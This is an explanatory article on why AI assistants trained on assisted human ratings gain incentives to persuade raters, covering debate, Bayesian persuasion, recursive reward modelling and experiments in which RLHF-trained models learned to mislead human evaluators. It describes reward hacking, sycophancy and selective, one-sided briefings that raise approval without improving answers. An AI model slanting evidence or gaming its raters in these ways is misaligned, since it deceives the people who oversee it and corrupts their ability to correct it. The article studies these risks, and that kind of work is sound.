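# Incentives for an assisting AI model to persuade the human raters who grade it

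## What assisted rating is, and where the incentive comes in

Developers train AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on the grades that human raters give the models' answers. Raters cannot always tell a good answer from a bad one, so a developer can have an AI model give them facts, arguments or criticism before they grade. A grade given with this help is an assisted rating. The help can improve ratings, but it also lets the assisting model influence the rater. If the developer trains the assisting model on the same ratings, training will favour whatever material raises them, whether or not it leaves the rater better informed.

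### From rating to reward

Training on human ratings runs in a loop. The model in training (the trainee) writes an answer. A rater grades it, or ranks it against another answer. The grade becomes a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the trainee so that answers with a high reward become more likely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts, and the last stage of training used 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

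The reward depends on how much raters liked an answer, not why they liked it. If two answers get the same grade, they influence the model being trained equally, even if one persuaded raters with good evidence and the other with a confident tone. The reward model also applies the raters' habits to answers that no person reads, so a weakness in their judgment affects training well beyond the answers they graded. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

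### Why raters get help, and why moral questions need it most

Human raters can't judge some answers without help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of machine code, which is too technical, a corporate network, which is too complex, and a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects come too late. A Google DeepMind team has worked on helping raters, and *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes its fact-checking assistant, which runs searches and writes the rater a report. The team chose fact-checking partly because facts are more objective than judgments of preference or quality, so the researchers can measure whether raters become more accurate.

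There is no such count for moral questions. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, aged 30 and 70. (The ages come from *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), which asked 289 people to choose between fictional patients.) Someone asks the trainee whether the hospital may prefer the younger patient because of her age. The trainee says yes, because the younger patient is likely to gain more years of life, and a rater has to grade that answer.

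The rater probably does not know the medicine. According to *Chronic Kidney Disease and the Aging Population*, 89.6% of US kidney recipients aged 35 to 49 survive five years, compared with 67.2% of those aged 65 and over. Yet transplantation appears to lower mortality at every age, and among patients aged 74 a transplant from a deceased donor was associated with a death rate about a third lower. The rater may not know the law either, or the arguments that specialists weigh. *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* (2021) is a non-binding white paper on who may join the waiting list, written by the ethics committee of the US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network. The committee accepts that patients with a longer life expectancy may gain the most years from a transplant. But it opposes age as a sole criterion, on grounds of justice and respect for persons, and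 cites two federal statutes against age discrimination. It adds that worries about patients not keeping to their treatment may be particularly high in adolescence and early adulthood, a point few raters would think of unprompted.

Suppose the rater learns all of this. The dispute remains. In *Defining the ethical considerations surrounding kidney transplantation*, many transplant experts called it unfair to favour patients who will live longer with the organ, while most accepted matching the healthiest organs to the healthiest candidates when organs are scarce. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, hold that where reasonable people reasonably disagree there is often no single correct moral answer, and so no answer key. (They also found that 52 of 69 papers testing the moral competence of language models compared the models with some reference standard anyway.)

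Moral judgments of this kind also change when no one is trying to influence them. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave the same people the same kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of presentation. Participants departed from their own usual choice about 10 to 18% of the time on average in controversial cases, and less than 1% of the time in the uncontroversial cases of the larger study. Raters' views are therefore already unstable in the controversial cases, where assistance matters most.

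Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, writing for the Google DeepMind team, argue for keeping humans in the rating process because people are by definition the source of information about human values, however hard that information is to get. They suggest AI assistance as one way to counter raters' biases. A commenter on their post objected that human conclusions shift with semi-arbitrary things such as a person's reading list or the framing of an argument, so "more accurate" has no single meaning. This objection applies especially to assisted rating, because the assistant supplies what the rater reads.

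### Four arrangements

What the assistance does to training depends on which model receives reward from the rating.

In unassisted rating, as with InstructGPT, the rater sees only the answer, and only the trainee gains from a high grade. The trainee still has an incentive to persuade, because its answer on the kidney can include reasons, a reassuring tone or a false suggestion of consensus. The rater has only her own knowledge to judge it by.

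Under self-argument, the trainee also makes the case for its own answer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this type, built at OpenAI. The model searched the web, quoted passages and wrote an answer from them. People then compared pairs of answers, each with its references. The trainee is rewarded for the answer and the evidence together. In the hospital case, it answers yes and also picks the medical and legal facts the rater will use to judge that answer.

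With a co-trained assistant, a second model writes the briefing, and the developer trains both models on the rater's grade. The assistant's incentive depends on how that grade becomes its reward. If the assistant gains when the answer scores high, the rater gets much the same briefing as under self-argument. If it gains when the answer scores low, it is a critic, and training favors a briefing that opens with the age-discrimination statutes and drops the survival figures, even where the trainee's answer is sound. A developer can also have the rater grade the help itself, but this rewards help that raters like, so a tidy briefing can score above a complete one. Splitting the work between two models does not remove the incentive to persuade the rater as long as both learn from that rater's grades.

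A frozen assistant receives no reward. Its weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, stay the same while the trainee changes. Its kidney briefing may be poor, or slanted by earlier training, but it does not get better at persuading this rater. The trainee is still rewarded for high grades, though, and can adapt to the assistant's fixed habits. If the assistant writes warmly about any answer that mentions years of life gained, the trainee will come to mention them. Leike and colleagues reproduce a similar result in video games, where an agent trained against a frozen reward model kept raising its predicted score while its real score collapsed. The parallel is loose because a frozen assistant only advises a human, who still decides the grade.

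### How true facts raise a rating

A rater may catch a false claim, but a selective choice of true ones is harder to catch. Suppose that under self-argument the trainee produces two versions of its argument for "yes, the hospital may prefer the younger patient". The first gives the five-year survival figures and adds that transplanted kidneys also last longer in younger recipients (75.4% still work after five years, against 60.9% in older recipients). It also mentions that the United States recognises a legal and ethical duty to put children first, as Engen and Barletta (2026) report in *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation*. The second gives the same survival figures but adds that transplants help older patients too, that the OPTN committee rejects age as a sole criterion, and that the duty to children does not apply to a 30-year-old woman.

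Suppose the rater gives eight out of ten to the one-sided version, in which every sentence is true, and six to the full version, which made her hesitate. The training update then makes the one-sided style more likely next time.

Without an answer key, nobody can say whether six was the right grade, but considering the opposite answer shows the defect in the process. If the trainee had said no, the same process would have favoured the statutes and the benefit to older patients and left out the survival figures. Because the process selects material to support whichever answer the trainee gave, the rater would receive an equally supportive file for a good answer or a bad one, and the file could not help her tell them apart.

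A rater who marked down one-sided briefings would reverse the incentive in the example, and developers can ask raters to do this. Nakano and colleagues told their raters to look for trustworthy references, and they credit that instruction, along with the search engine's own filtering, for their model's preference for reliable sources. But a missing fact is harder to notice than a bad source, which the rater can see on the page. She would have to know the fact already, and she needed assistance because she didn't.

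### Terms, and why no intention is needed

Persuasion means changing a rater's view by what one communicates. It includes informing, which uses means that would also help the rater reject a bad answer, and manipulation, which works regardless of the answer's merit, through fabrication, selective evidence or pressure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses covertness as one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because a persuaded person generally knows that someone is trying to change her mind. This distinction is less useful for assisted rating, because the rater knows that the assistant is arguing for something but not what its briefing omits.

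Sycophancy means fitting the answer to what the rater already believes or wants to hear. In the hospital case, a trainee that has detected a rater's sympathy for elderly patients changes its answer from yes to no. Reward hacking is the general term for raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Leike and colleagues distinguish gaming, which exploits a flaw in the reward function, from tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward, including the human feedback. A slanted briefing fits neither category well. It acts on the feedback, but does so through a channel that the developer built for that purpose.

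A model can have an incentive to persuade its raters without intending to deceive them. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training, and they treat intent as a separate matter. The strongest version of WebGPT, for example, wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the one with the highest predicted rating. If convincing references raise that prediction, this process favours answers that have them, even if the model doesn't plan to persuade anyone.

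Carroll and colleagues note that limited data, too little training or low capacity can keep a system from ever acting on an incentive. They add that a system with little power to influence people will have little incentive to try. This second limit does not apply to assisted rating, because the assistant's job is to influence the rater.

### Early history

Two proposals from 2018 set the pattern for assisted rating. One, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), describes a game in which two AI agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements to win the verdict of a human judge. Both agents learn from that verdict, so both have reason to be convincing. Irving and his coauthors hoped debate would work because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and because each agent chooses its own answer, so the rules don't require either one to fool the judge.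 They acknowledged that people tend to judge arguments by their prior beliefs, and thought one could easily doubt that debate works for complex moral questions while accepting that it works for telling a cat from a dog in a picture.

Later that year, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling. Developers train a first agent on ordinary ratings, use it to help people rate a second, more capable agent, use the second to help rate a third, and so on. For an agent that writes novels, the helper might summarise the plot and check the grammar. People grade the help as well as the novel. Leike and colleagues said that all these agents might share parameters or even be copies of one model, which makes it harder to distinguish a separate assistant from a trainee arguing for itself. They left open whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate from one round to the next.

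Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT cite references because checking a claim against a source is easier for labelers than researching it from scratch. They explicitly warned that this gave models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They reported early signs of this and expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more challenging or subjective questions. The signs were that the model tended to accept the assumptions built into a question. This is weak evidence, because accepting assumptions is related to cherry-picking but not an example of it, and could have other causes. The incentive doesn't depend on these signs, since it follows from having labelers grade answers using references the model chose.

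They named debate as a possible remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still builds on debate and recursive assistance, and calls for experiments to test whether human judges are good enough for debate to work. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single expert argued for one answer.

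## Theory: why rewarding ratings rewards persuasion

Using ratings as rewards gives the assistant an incentive to persuade its raters, and a little notation makes this exact. How much harm the incentive does is harder to determine. Economists have long studied a similar question, with a prosecutor or a salesman in the assistant's place. In some of their models, a perfectly rational listener gains nothing from the help, and in others she learns everything. The results depend on the models' assumptions, which one can compare with real raters.

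### The reward as an expected rating

Call the trainee's answer y and the assistant's message m. On the kidney question, y is "yes, the hospital may prefer the younger patient" and m is the briefing. The reward for the pair is the rating it gets on average:

R(y, m) = E[rating | y, m]

E is the average over raters, and the bar means "given". Training adjusts the model to raise the average of R over everything it writes.

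A simple model of what goes into a rating comes from Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. An evaluator cares about certain features of an answer, such as whether it is accurate or dangerous, and puts a value on each. Her feedback is the sum, over all features, of that value times the degree to which she believes the feature is present. Write v for the value of a feature, t for the degree to which the answer truly has it, and b for the degree to which she believes it does. Then

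rating = Σ v·b = Σ v·t + Σ v·(b − t)

The v·t term is the answer's worth by the rater's own values, and the (b − t) term is what her mistakes add or subtract. The trainee can raise the rating by writing a better answer. The assistant can raise it by correcting a mistake that counted against the answer, or by creating one that counts in its favour. Gains from all three count equally in R.

Policy-gradient training, the usual family of methods, makes an output more likely in proportion to how far its reward is above the average. Suppose the model starts by writing each of the two briefings from the hospital case half the time: the one-sided one, which was rated eight, and the full one, which was rated six. In the simplest version, a single adjustable number controls the choice, the log-odds of writing the one-sided briefing. If each update moves that number by the full gradient, the one-sided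 briefing makes up 62% of the output after one update, 73% after two and 80% after three. The percentages would be the same if the two extra points had come from a real improvement in the answer.

An update under self-argument changes the probabilities of both y and m, while an update with a frozen assistant changes only the probabilities of y. In the frozen case, the reward for y is R averaged over the messages the assistant would write about it. If a critic's reward rises when the rating falls, the sign of R flips.

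The formula is harder to apply to moral questions. Lang and Forré treat the values v as fixed, but moral arguments often target those values. A rater who reads about the age-discrimination statutes may come to care more about equal treatment than she did before. The split between worth and mistake then depends on whether the answer's worth is measured by her values before the briefing or after it. The reward is the same either way, since R counts the rating she finally gives.

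### What a rational rater can be led to approve

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that knowing what the assistant wants, and discounting what it says accordingly, protects a rater much less than one would expect. In their example, a prosecutor who wants convictions tries to persuade a judge who wants to be right. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run (which tests, which witnesses) and must report its full outcome. The judge knows all this and updates her beliefs without error by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

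Their numbers apply here unchanged. Out of 100 answers, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The rater approves an answer if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without help she rejects everything, because each answer has only a 30% chance of being good. An assistant that tells her the quality of every answer gets 30 approvals, all of them correct. But suppose the assistant recommends all 30 good answers and 30 of the 70 bad ones. When the rater sees a recommendation, she works out that 30 of the 60 recommended answers are good, which just meets her 50% threshold, so she approves all 60.

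| What the assistant does | Approvals per 100 | Wrong approvals | Rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no information | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Reveals the quality of every answer | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Recommends every good answer and 3 in 7 bad ones | 60 | 30 | 70% |

The assistant has doubled its approvals, and half of them are wrong. The rater is right about the 30 good answers she approves and the 40 bad ones she rejects, which gives her an accuracy of 70%, exactly what she would get by rejecting everything unread. She made no mistake anywhere. Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with, and they do: 60 answers at 50%, 40 answers at zero. The assistant can't push further, though. If it recommended 31 bad answers, the chance behind a recommendation would drop to 30 in 61, and she would approve none. (At exactly 50% she could go either way. Kamenica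 and Gentzkow let ties go to the persuader, but recommending 29 bad answers instead of 30 would give her a strict reason to approve.)

Under the best policy for the assistant, the rater never rejects a good answer, so a developer who audited only her rejections would find no errors, even though her false-positive rate is 43%. If the trainee is already fairly good, the assistant does best by telling her nothing. With 60 good answers in 100, a rater with the same 50% bar approves everything by default, including the 40 bad ones, so any information that changed her mind could only reduce approvals. This case may be more relevant to a model late in training.

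A stricter bar helps by some measures. If the rater approves only when she is at least 90% sure an answer is good, the assistant can get at most 0.3 divided by 0.9, or about 33 approvals per 100 answers, of which about 3 are wrong. But a rational rater sets her bar at 90% because she considers a wrong approval nine times as bad as a missed good answer. The harm from the wrong approvals therefore cancels the benefit of the 30 right ones, and she is again no better off than if she had rejected everything.

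The assistant's gain also depends on the form of the rating. In the example, the rater gives a yes-or-no verdict, which jumps from no to yes when her probability reaches a threshold. If she instead reported her exact probability as the grade, the average grade would be 30% whatever the assistant revealed, so it would gain nothing by revealing information selectively. A grade out of ten comes closer to a probability only if raters use the scale that way, and a rater who gives an eight usually isn't reporting an 80% probability.

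All this assumes that the assistant commits to a policy, that the rater knows the policy, and that the result reaches her undistorted. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the example of a school's grading policy. Employers can interpret a grade if they know how the school assigns grades across a large population of students. A language model's weights fix a policy, meaning a rule that turns answers into messages, possibly with some randomness. But raters seldom know that rule, and each training update changes it.

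Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their persuader gains at least as much as one in any other communication game with the same rational receiver, so 60 approvals is the most the assistant can get from a rater who understands it correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) suggests how a rater could come to misunderstand the assistant. One of its proofs uses a sender who has made no commitment, runs a test several times and reveals only the highest result. Suppose an assistant has a check that every good answer passes and that a bad answer passes by luck 10.6% of the time. It runs the check five times on each answer and shows the rater only the best result. A bad answer now passes 3 times in 7, as before. A rater who knows about the five attempts concludes that an answer that passes has a 50% chance of being good. A rater who thinks there was one attempt puts the chance at 80%,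 and she will approve the same 60 answers even if she requires a 75% chance. WebGPT makes a similar selection when it writes 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating, though it selects on predicted approval rather than on a test of quality.

### Verifiable facts and the meaning of silence

A more hopeful result comes from two 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In their setting, as Kamenica and Gentzkow describe it, the sender must tell the truth but not necessarily the whole truth. Hiding bad news fails if the facts are verifiable and the listener treats silence as a bad sign.

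Suppose answers of quality 2, 4, 6 and 8 are equally common, and the assistant knows each answer's quality and can prove it. If it never offers proof, the rater assumes each answer is average and grades it 5. The assistant can then get higher grades by proving its 6s and 8s. Once it does, only 2s and 4s arrive without proof, so the rater grades those 3. The assistant now gains by proving the 4s too, which leaves only the 2s without proof. Economists call this unravelling. In the example with 100 answers, the good answers would come with proof, and the rater would reject the rest and get all 100 right.

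Whether a rational rater learns everything or nothing depends largely on who decides what to find out. Unravelling requires an assistant that already knows how good the answer is and a rater who knows that it knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can avoid that position by never ordering the decisive test. Kamenica explains that their result survives even if the sender can choose what to reveal instead of committing to report everything, provided that its messages are verifiable and that it first chooses, in public, how much it will learn. Suspicion of silence forces the assistant to reveal what it has found, but puts no comparable pressure on an assistant that never looked. A model with a search engine picks its own queries, and a rater who reads the two best sources for "yes" can't see the query it didn't run.

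Approve-or-reject verdicts weaken unravelling further. Suppose the four possible qualities are the same as before, but the rater approves any answer she expects to be at least a 5.5. An assistant whose answer is a 4 or better can truthfully say that it is "at least a 4". If she takes that at face value, she expects a 6 and approves. An assistant with an 8 already gets approval this way, so it has no reason to say more, and the unravelling never starts. To avoid approving 4s, she would have to read every vague statement as the worst thing it could mean, which is hard to do with ordinary prose because nearly every sentence is vague in some respect.

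Moral arguments break more of the assumptions:

- *Verifiability.* The rater can check the five-year survival figures and the text of the statutes. She can't check in the same way whether justice forbids the use of age as a criterion. A transplant committee's view on the matter is a fact she can look up, but the correctness of that view is not.
- *Knowing what could have been disclosed.* Silence is bad news only to someone who notices it, and a rater won't miss an argument she has never heard of.
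- *Agreement on which facts are bad news.* Everyone ranks an 8 above a 6. But one rater takes the statutes as a strong reason against "yes", while another thinks the law has little to do with the moral question. If neither the rater nor the assistant can say which way an omitted fact would have counted, its omission reveals little.
- *A limited stock of evidence.* A model can always produce one more consideration for either side, so every briefing leaves out most of what it could have contained. An omission that has an innocent explanation gives the rater little reason to mark the answer down.

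The bleaker model is also hard to apply to moral questions, because it requires a definite set of possible states of the world, such as "good answer" and "bad answer". A LessWrong post, also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, connects the model to worries about persuasive AI, and the discussion there includes a doubt that anyone could define this set in most practical cases. Where reasonable people disagree about the right answer, the claim that half of the approvals are wrong may have no clear meaning. The doubling of approvals is more robust, because it requires only a rater who thinks there is something to get right, holds beliefs about it and approves once their confidence reaches a threshold. An AI may therefore still have an incentive to persuade raters on moral questions, even if no one can measure the damage.

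### When an incentive exists, and when a model acts on it

The economic models assume an assistant that is already skilled at pursuing approvals. A trained model may or may not become one. Causal influence diagrams, which Carroll and colleagues explain following work by Everitt and colleagues, help separate the question of what such an assistant would do from the question of whether training produces one. The arrows in a diagram represent causes, and the nodes represent the system's decisions, the relevant features of the environment, and the utility, which is the quantity that training increases. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a feature if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that feature to its utility, meaning that it can change its utility by changing that feature.

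In the diagram for assisted rating, the decision is the answer together with the message, and the utility is the rating. The other two nodes are the quality of the answer and the rater's belief about that quality. Arrows run from the decision to both of these nodes, from the quality to the belief, and from the belief to the rating. No arrow runs directly from the quality to the rating, because the rater can only grade the answer according to what she believes about its quality.

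An incentive to control the rater's beliefs therefore exists whenever ratings become reward, with or without a frozen assistant. The incentive to improve the answer is less robust because it depends on quality affecting the rater's belief. Where the rater can't detect quality, only the message and the wording can affect that belief.

A serious limitation of the diagram is that an honest briefing and a slanted one follow the same path. An incentive to control beliefs covers both informing and manipulating, so its existence doesn't show that a system is doing anything wrong. Carroll and colleagues raise the related problem that a diagram gives a person's beliefs and preferences separate nodes, while a model may not represent them separately. On the kidney question, even the rater might not be able to say whether the briefing changed what she believes or what she wants.

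The standard remedies also fit poorly. Carroll and colleagues list three: limiting what the system can do to people, penalising influence, and training the system as though its outputs had no effect on them. Path-specific objectives use the third approach by leaving chosen arrows in the diagram out of the training calculation. Decoupled approval instead separates the action a system carries out from the action it gets feedback on. An assistant that had no influence on the rater's beliefs would be useless, so a remedy has to block some kinds of influence and allow others, but the diagram doesn't show the difference between them.

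Shortening the model's planning horizon would not remove its incentive to persuade raters either. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender system that picks posts for a user over many steps and earns a reward at each. If the system is trained to maximize the sum of these rewards, it has an incentive to change the user now so that she is easier to please later. A system trained only to maximize the next click would have no incentive to shape her future tastes. In assisted rating, however, the model's briefing changes the rater and earns the reward within a single step.

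A model can have this incentive and never act on it. Apart from the limits of data and capacity, Carroll and colleagues mention that training can settle on a local optimum, a strategy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Training can also only reinforce what the model already writes from time to time, as the arithmetic of the two briefings shows. Starting from an even split, three updates brought the one-sided briefing to 80%. If the model starts by writing it once in a thousand times, the same rule needs about 500 updates to reach the even split. A real run learns from a limited sample of outputs, which might never include the one-sided briefing.

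A language model can write manipulatively without any incentive from ratings, because it learned from human text that contains manipulation. So a slanted briefing found after training isn't proof that the ratings caused the slant. Carroll and colleagues point to a test that would help, which is to change how actions affect the world and see whether the system adapts. The test comes from work by Kenton and colleagues on how to identify agents. In assisted rating, one could train with raters who mark down one-sided briefings and check whether the briefings become balanced or keep the same influence in a less visible way.

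### A rater who rewards the less expected answer

In the theoretical models discussed so far, the rater's only defence is to reason well about what she sees. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) shows that how she breaks ties can also change what AI systems have an incentive to write. Its leading application is training chatbots on human comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one question, one from a system with access to the relevant information (the expert) and the other from a system that is guessing (the quack). She wants to pick the expert, while both systems are rewarded only for being chosen.

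The correct answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert knows it, but the quack doesn't. The evaluator has her own estimate, which is off by at most e. If an answer is further than e from her estimate, she knows it is wrong. If the expert's and the quack's answers are both within e of it, she has no reason to believe one more than the other.

If e = 0.5, a guess at the centre of the scale falls within the evaluator's margin 50% of the time, and a guess at either end 25% of the time. If she tosses a coin whenever both answers look plausible, the central guess wins 25% of the time and the guess at the end 12.5%. A system that is guessing therefore moves towards the middle, where the evaluator is most likely to believe it. Hörner and Onuchic call this pandering and interpret it as a form of sycophancy.

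Now suppose that, when both answers look plausible, she favours the more extreme one, meaning the one that was less likely in advance to look plausible. If she favours it by the right amount, a plausible guess at the end of the scale wins 83% of the time and a plausible guess at the centre 42%. After accounting for the chance that each guess looks plausible in the first place, both win about 21% of the time, so the quack gains nothing by guessing the centre. In the resulting equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy, the expert tells the truth and the quack spreads guesses over the scale just as true answers are spread. The evaluator picks the expert 79% of the time, and no other communication procedure, including a more elaborate debate between the two, would let her do better in this setting. She also never has to choose an answer that she finds less credible, because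 she favours the extreme answer only in ties.

The incentive to pander goes away, but the quack still wins about a fifth of the comparisons. Hörner and Onuchic find that some pandering returns when correct answers cluster in the middle of the scale or when one system starts with a better reputation. For example, if the evaluator gives one system a 60% chance of being the expert and e is 0.5, that system keeps to the middle two-thirds of the scale whenever it has to guess. A milder form returns when the errors in the evaluator's own estimate are smoother. The expert stays truthful in all these variations. But if both systems have independent partial information, so that neither knows more than the other, the argument for truthfulness no longer applies. The theorem also concerns only the model's best equilibrium, and there are others, including one in which both answers are noise.

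Real raters would have to do several unusual things. They would have to look for the better-informed answer, even though a developer may have asked them which one they prefer. They would need some idea of how correct answers are distributed to know which of two plausible answers is less expected. They would also have to favour the less expected answer by the right amount. A rater who always chose the more extreme of two plausible answers would never choose a guess at the centre, and systems that guess would learn to avoid the centre. A developer could perhaps build this preference into the reward calculation instead, but would then need to know what each rater finds plausible.

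The theoretical model also describes two rival answers and no assistant. It is closest to WebGPT's comparisons, where each answer had its own references, and it offers little insight into an assistant that briefs a rater on a single answer. The mismatch is deeper for moral questions, because the proof requires one system to have access to the truth. On the kidney question, an AI system can be better informed about survival rates and the law. But if there is no single correct verdict, neither system can be the expert on the verdict itself. A rater who leaned towards the less expected moral view would then be rewarding unusual opinions without any assurance that they came from better information.

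### Correcting for what the rater believes

Lang and Forré instead have the developer try to work out what the rater believed when she gave the rating, even if she goes on making mistakes. They cite an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A positive rating then rewards the wrong behaviour. If the developer knows that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, the same rating becomes evidence that she values grasping, and the developer can reward real grasps from then on.

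The inference is ordinary algebra. In one example, a child rates four stories, and the developer knows how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction she perceives in each. Her ratings give four equations with four unknowns. Solving them shows that she likes non-linear stories (2) and scary ones (1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

Another of their examples shows how the inference can fail. An evaluator grades four blocks of computer code and sees no security vulnerabilities, though one block contains one. Her ratings would be the same whether she liked or disliked vulnerabilities, so a reward function that assigns positive value to them fits her feedback perfectly. Lang and Forré then add a fifth block, in which she does notice a vulnerability. She still misses the earlier one, but the developer can now infer her values because the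 developer knows what she saw in each block. Their general condition is that the features she believes she sees across all the examples must vary enough to account for every combination of features that can actually occur. In particular, she must notice each possible defect at least some of the time.

The defect in a one-sided briefing is an omission, so the condition requires that raters sometimes notice omissions and that the developer know when they did. Unravelling requires more, because the rater has to be suspicious every time. The condition could also guide the choice of examples. A developer might include briefings with gaps that raters are sure to see, to learn how much raters mind them.

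Knowing what the rater believes is the hard part. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a substitute is enough if it can express every combination of values and feedback that the true model of the rater's beliefs allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large language model. That model would have to make the same mistakes as the human, so they consider prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper is theoretical and doesn't test any of the three options.

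An assistant makes the task harder in two ways. First, the rater's beliefs depend on the assistant's briefing as well as the answer, so the developer has to model how briefings change beliefs while the assistant keeps changing its briefings during training. A model fitted to raters' earlier responses may not describe how they respond to new arguments, and training will favour whatever arguments the model fails to correct for. Second, the method assumes that the rater's values stay fixed while her beliefs become mistaken. If a briefing on the kidney case leads her to care more about years of life and less about equal treatment, the method will attribute the change to her beliefs, or average it into a set of values she never held.

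## Experiments in which one model both answers and argues

To test whether ratings cause a model to slant its briefings, researchers have to train a model on someone's approval, see what changes, and ideally train it again with a different reward. Five studies train models on approval. In four, the model defends or supplies its own answer, and in the fifth it argues for a side the researchers assign. Two of the studies include a comparison model rewarded only for correct answers, and in one, recruited people judged the results.

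### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks with answer keys for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model got a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, and a question with two possible answers. It had to pick one answer and argue for it, which is self-argument. In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs for problems with an average of 34 tests each.

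Nobody rated answers during training. For the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on earlier arguments about such passages, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programming task, the researchers first observed that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward matched human verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as closely as one person's verdicts matched another's (0.63).

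Afterwards, thirty-five experienced readers judged the model's answers to questions about a passage. They had three minutes per question, could consult the passage, and were paid more for a correct verdict. Ten students with Python experience judged the model's programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

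| Reward during training | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that rate can't come from a change in which questions it failed. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

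Wen and colleagues also trained models with the answer key itself as the reward, and had people judge 160 of the original 250 questions again. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate went up much less. So the persuasion depended on what earned the reward. But in the reading task, the reward for correct answers ignored the argument, and evaluators often chose "unsure" because the arguments were unconvincing. Rewarding correctness removed most of the pressure to mislead people, but gave the model no incentive to write informative arguments.

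The size of these effects is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found two serious faults in the code for the reading task. The training program cut each story off after 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, because it usually lacks the text it needs and its reward can't reflect whether its answers are correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

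They then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer Llama and step-by-step reasoning, and giving both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. They didn't repeat the human evaluation.

Chandna and colleagues blame the original reward hacking entirely on the missing text, but their check doesn't quite support this. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet they saw no reward hacking. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking when the reward rises and accuracy falls, whereas Wen and colleagues' claim required only that accuracy stay flat.

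Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. The critics object that the original paper mentions neither choice. The two sides disagree less about the programming task, where about a third of the problem statements were cut short. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this truncation explained most of the effect.

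The critique limits what the result shows about assisted rating but doesn't overturn it. Raters need assistance because they can't check the answers themselves, so a reward computed without the story is realistic. But the model being trained had no access to the story either, which left it with nothing to offer except persuasion. A model that briefs a rater on the kidney question, by contrast, can look up the survival figures and the statutes. The increases in the reading task therefore don't show how much a well-informed model would mislead people, and the programming result is more reliable.

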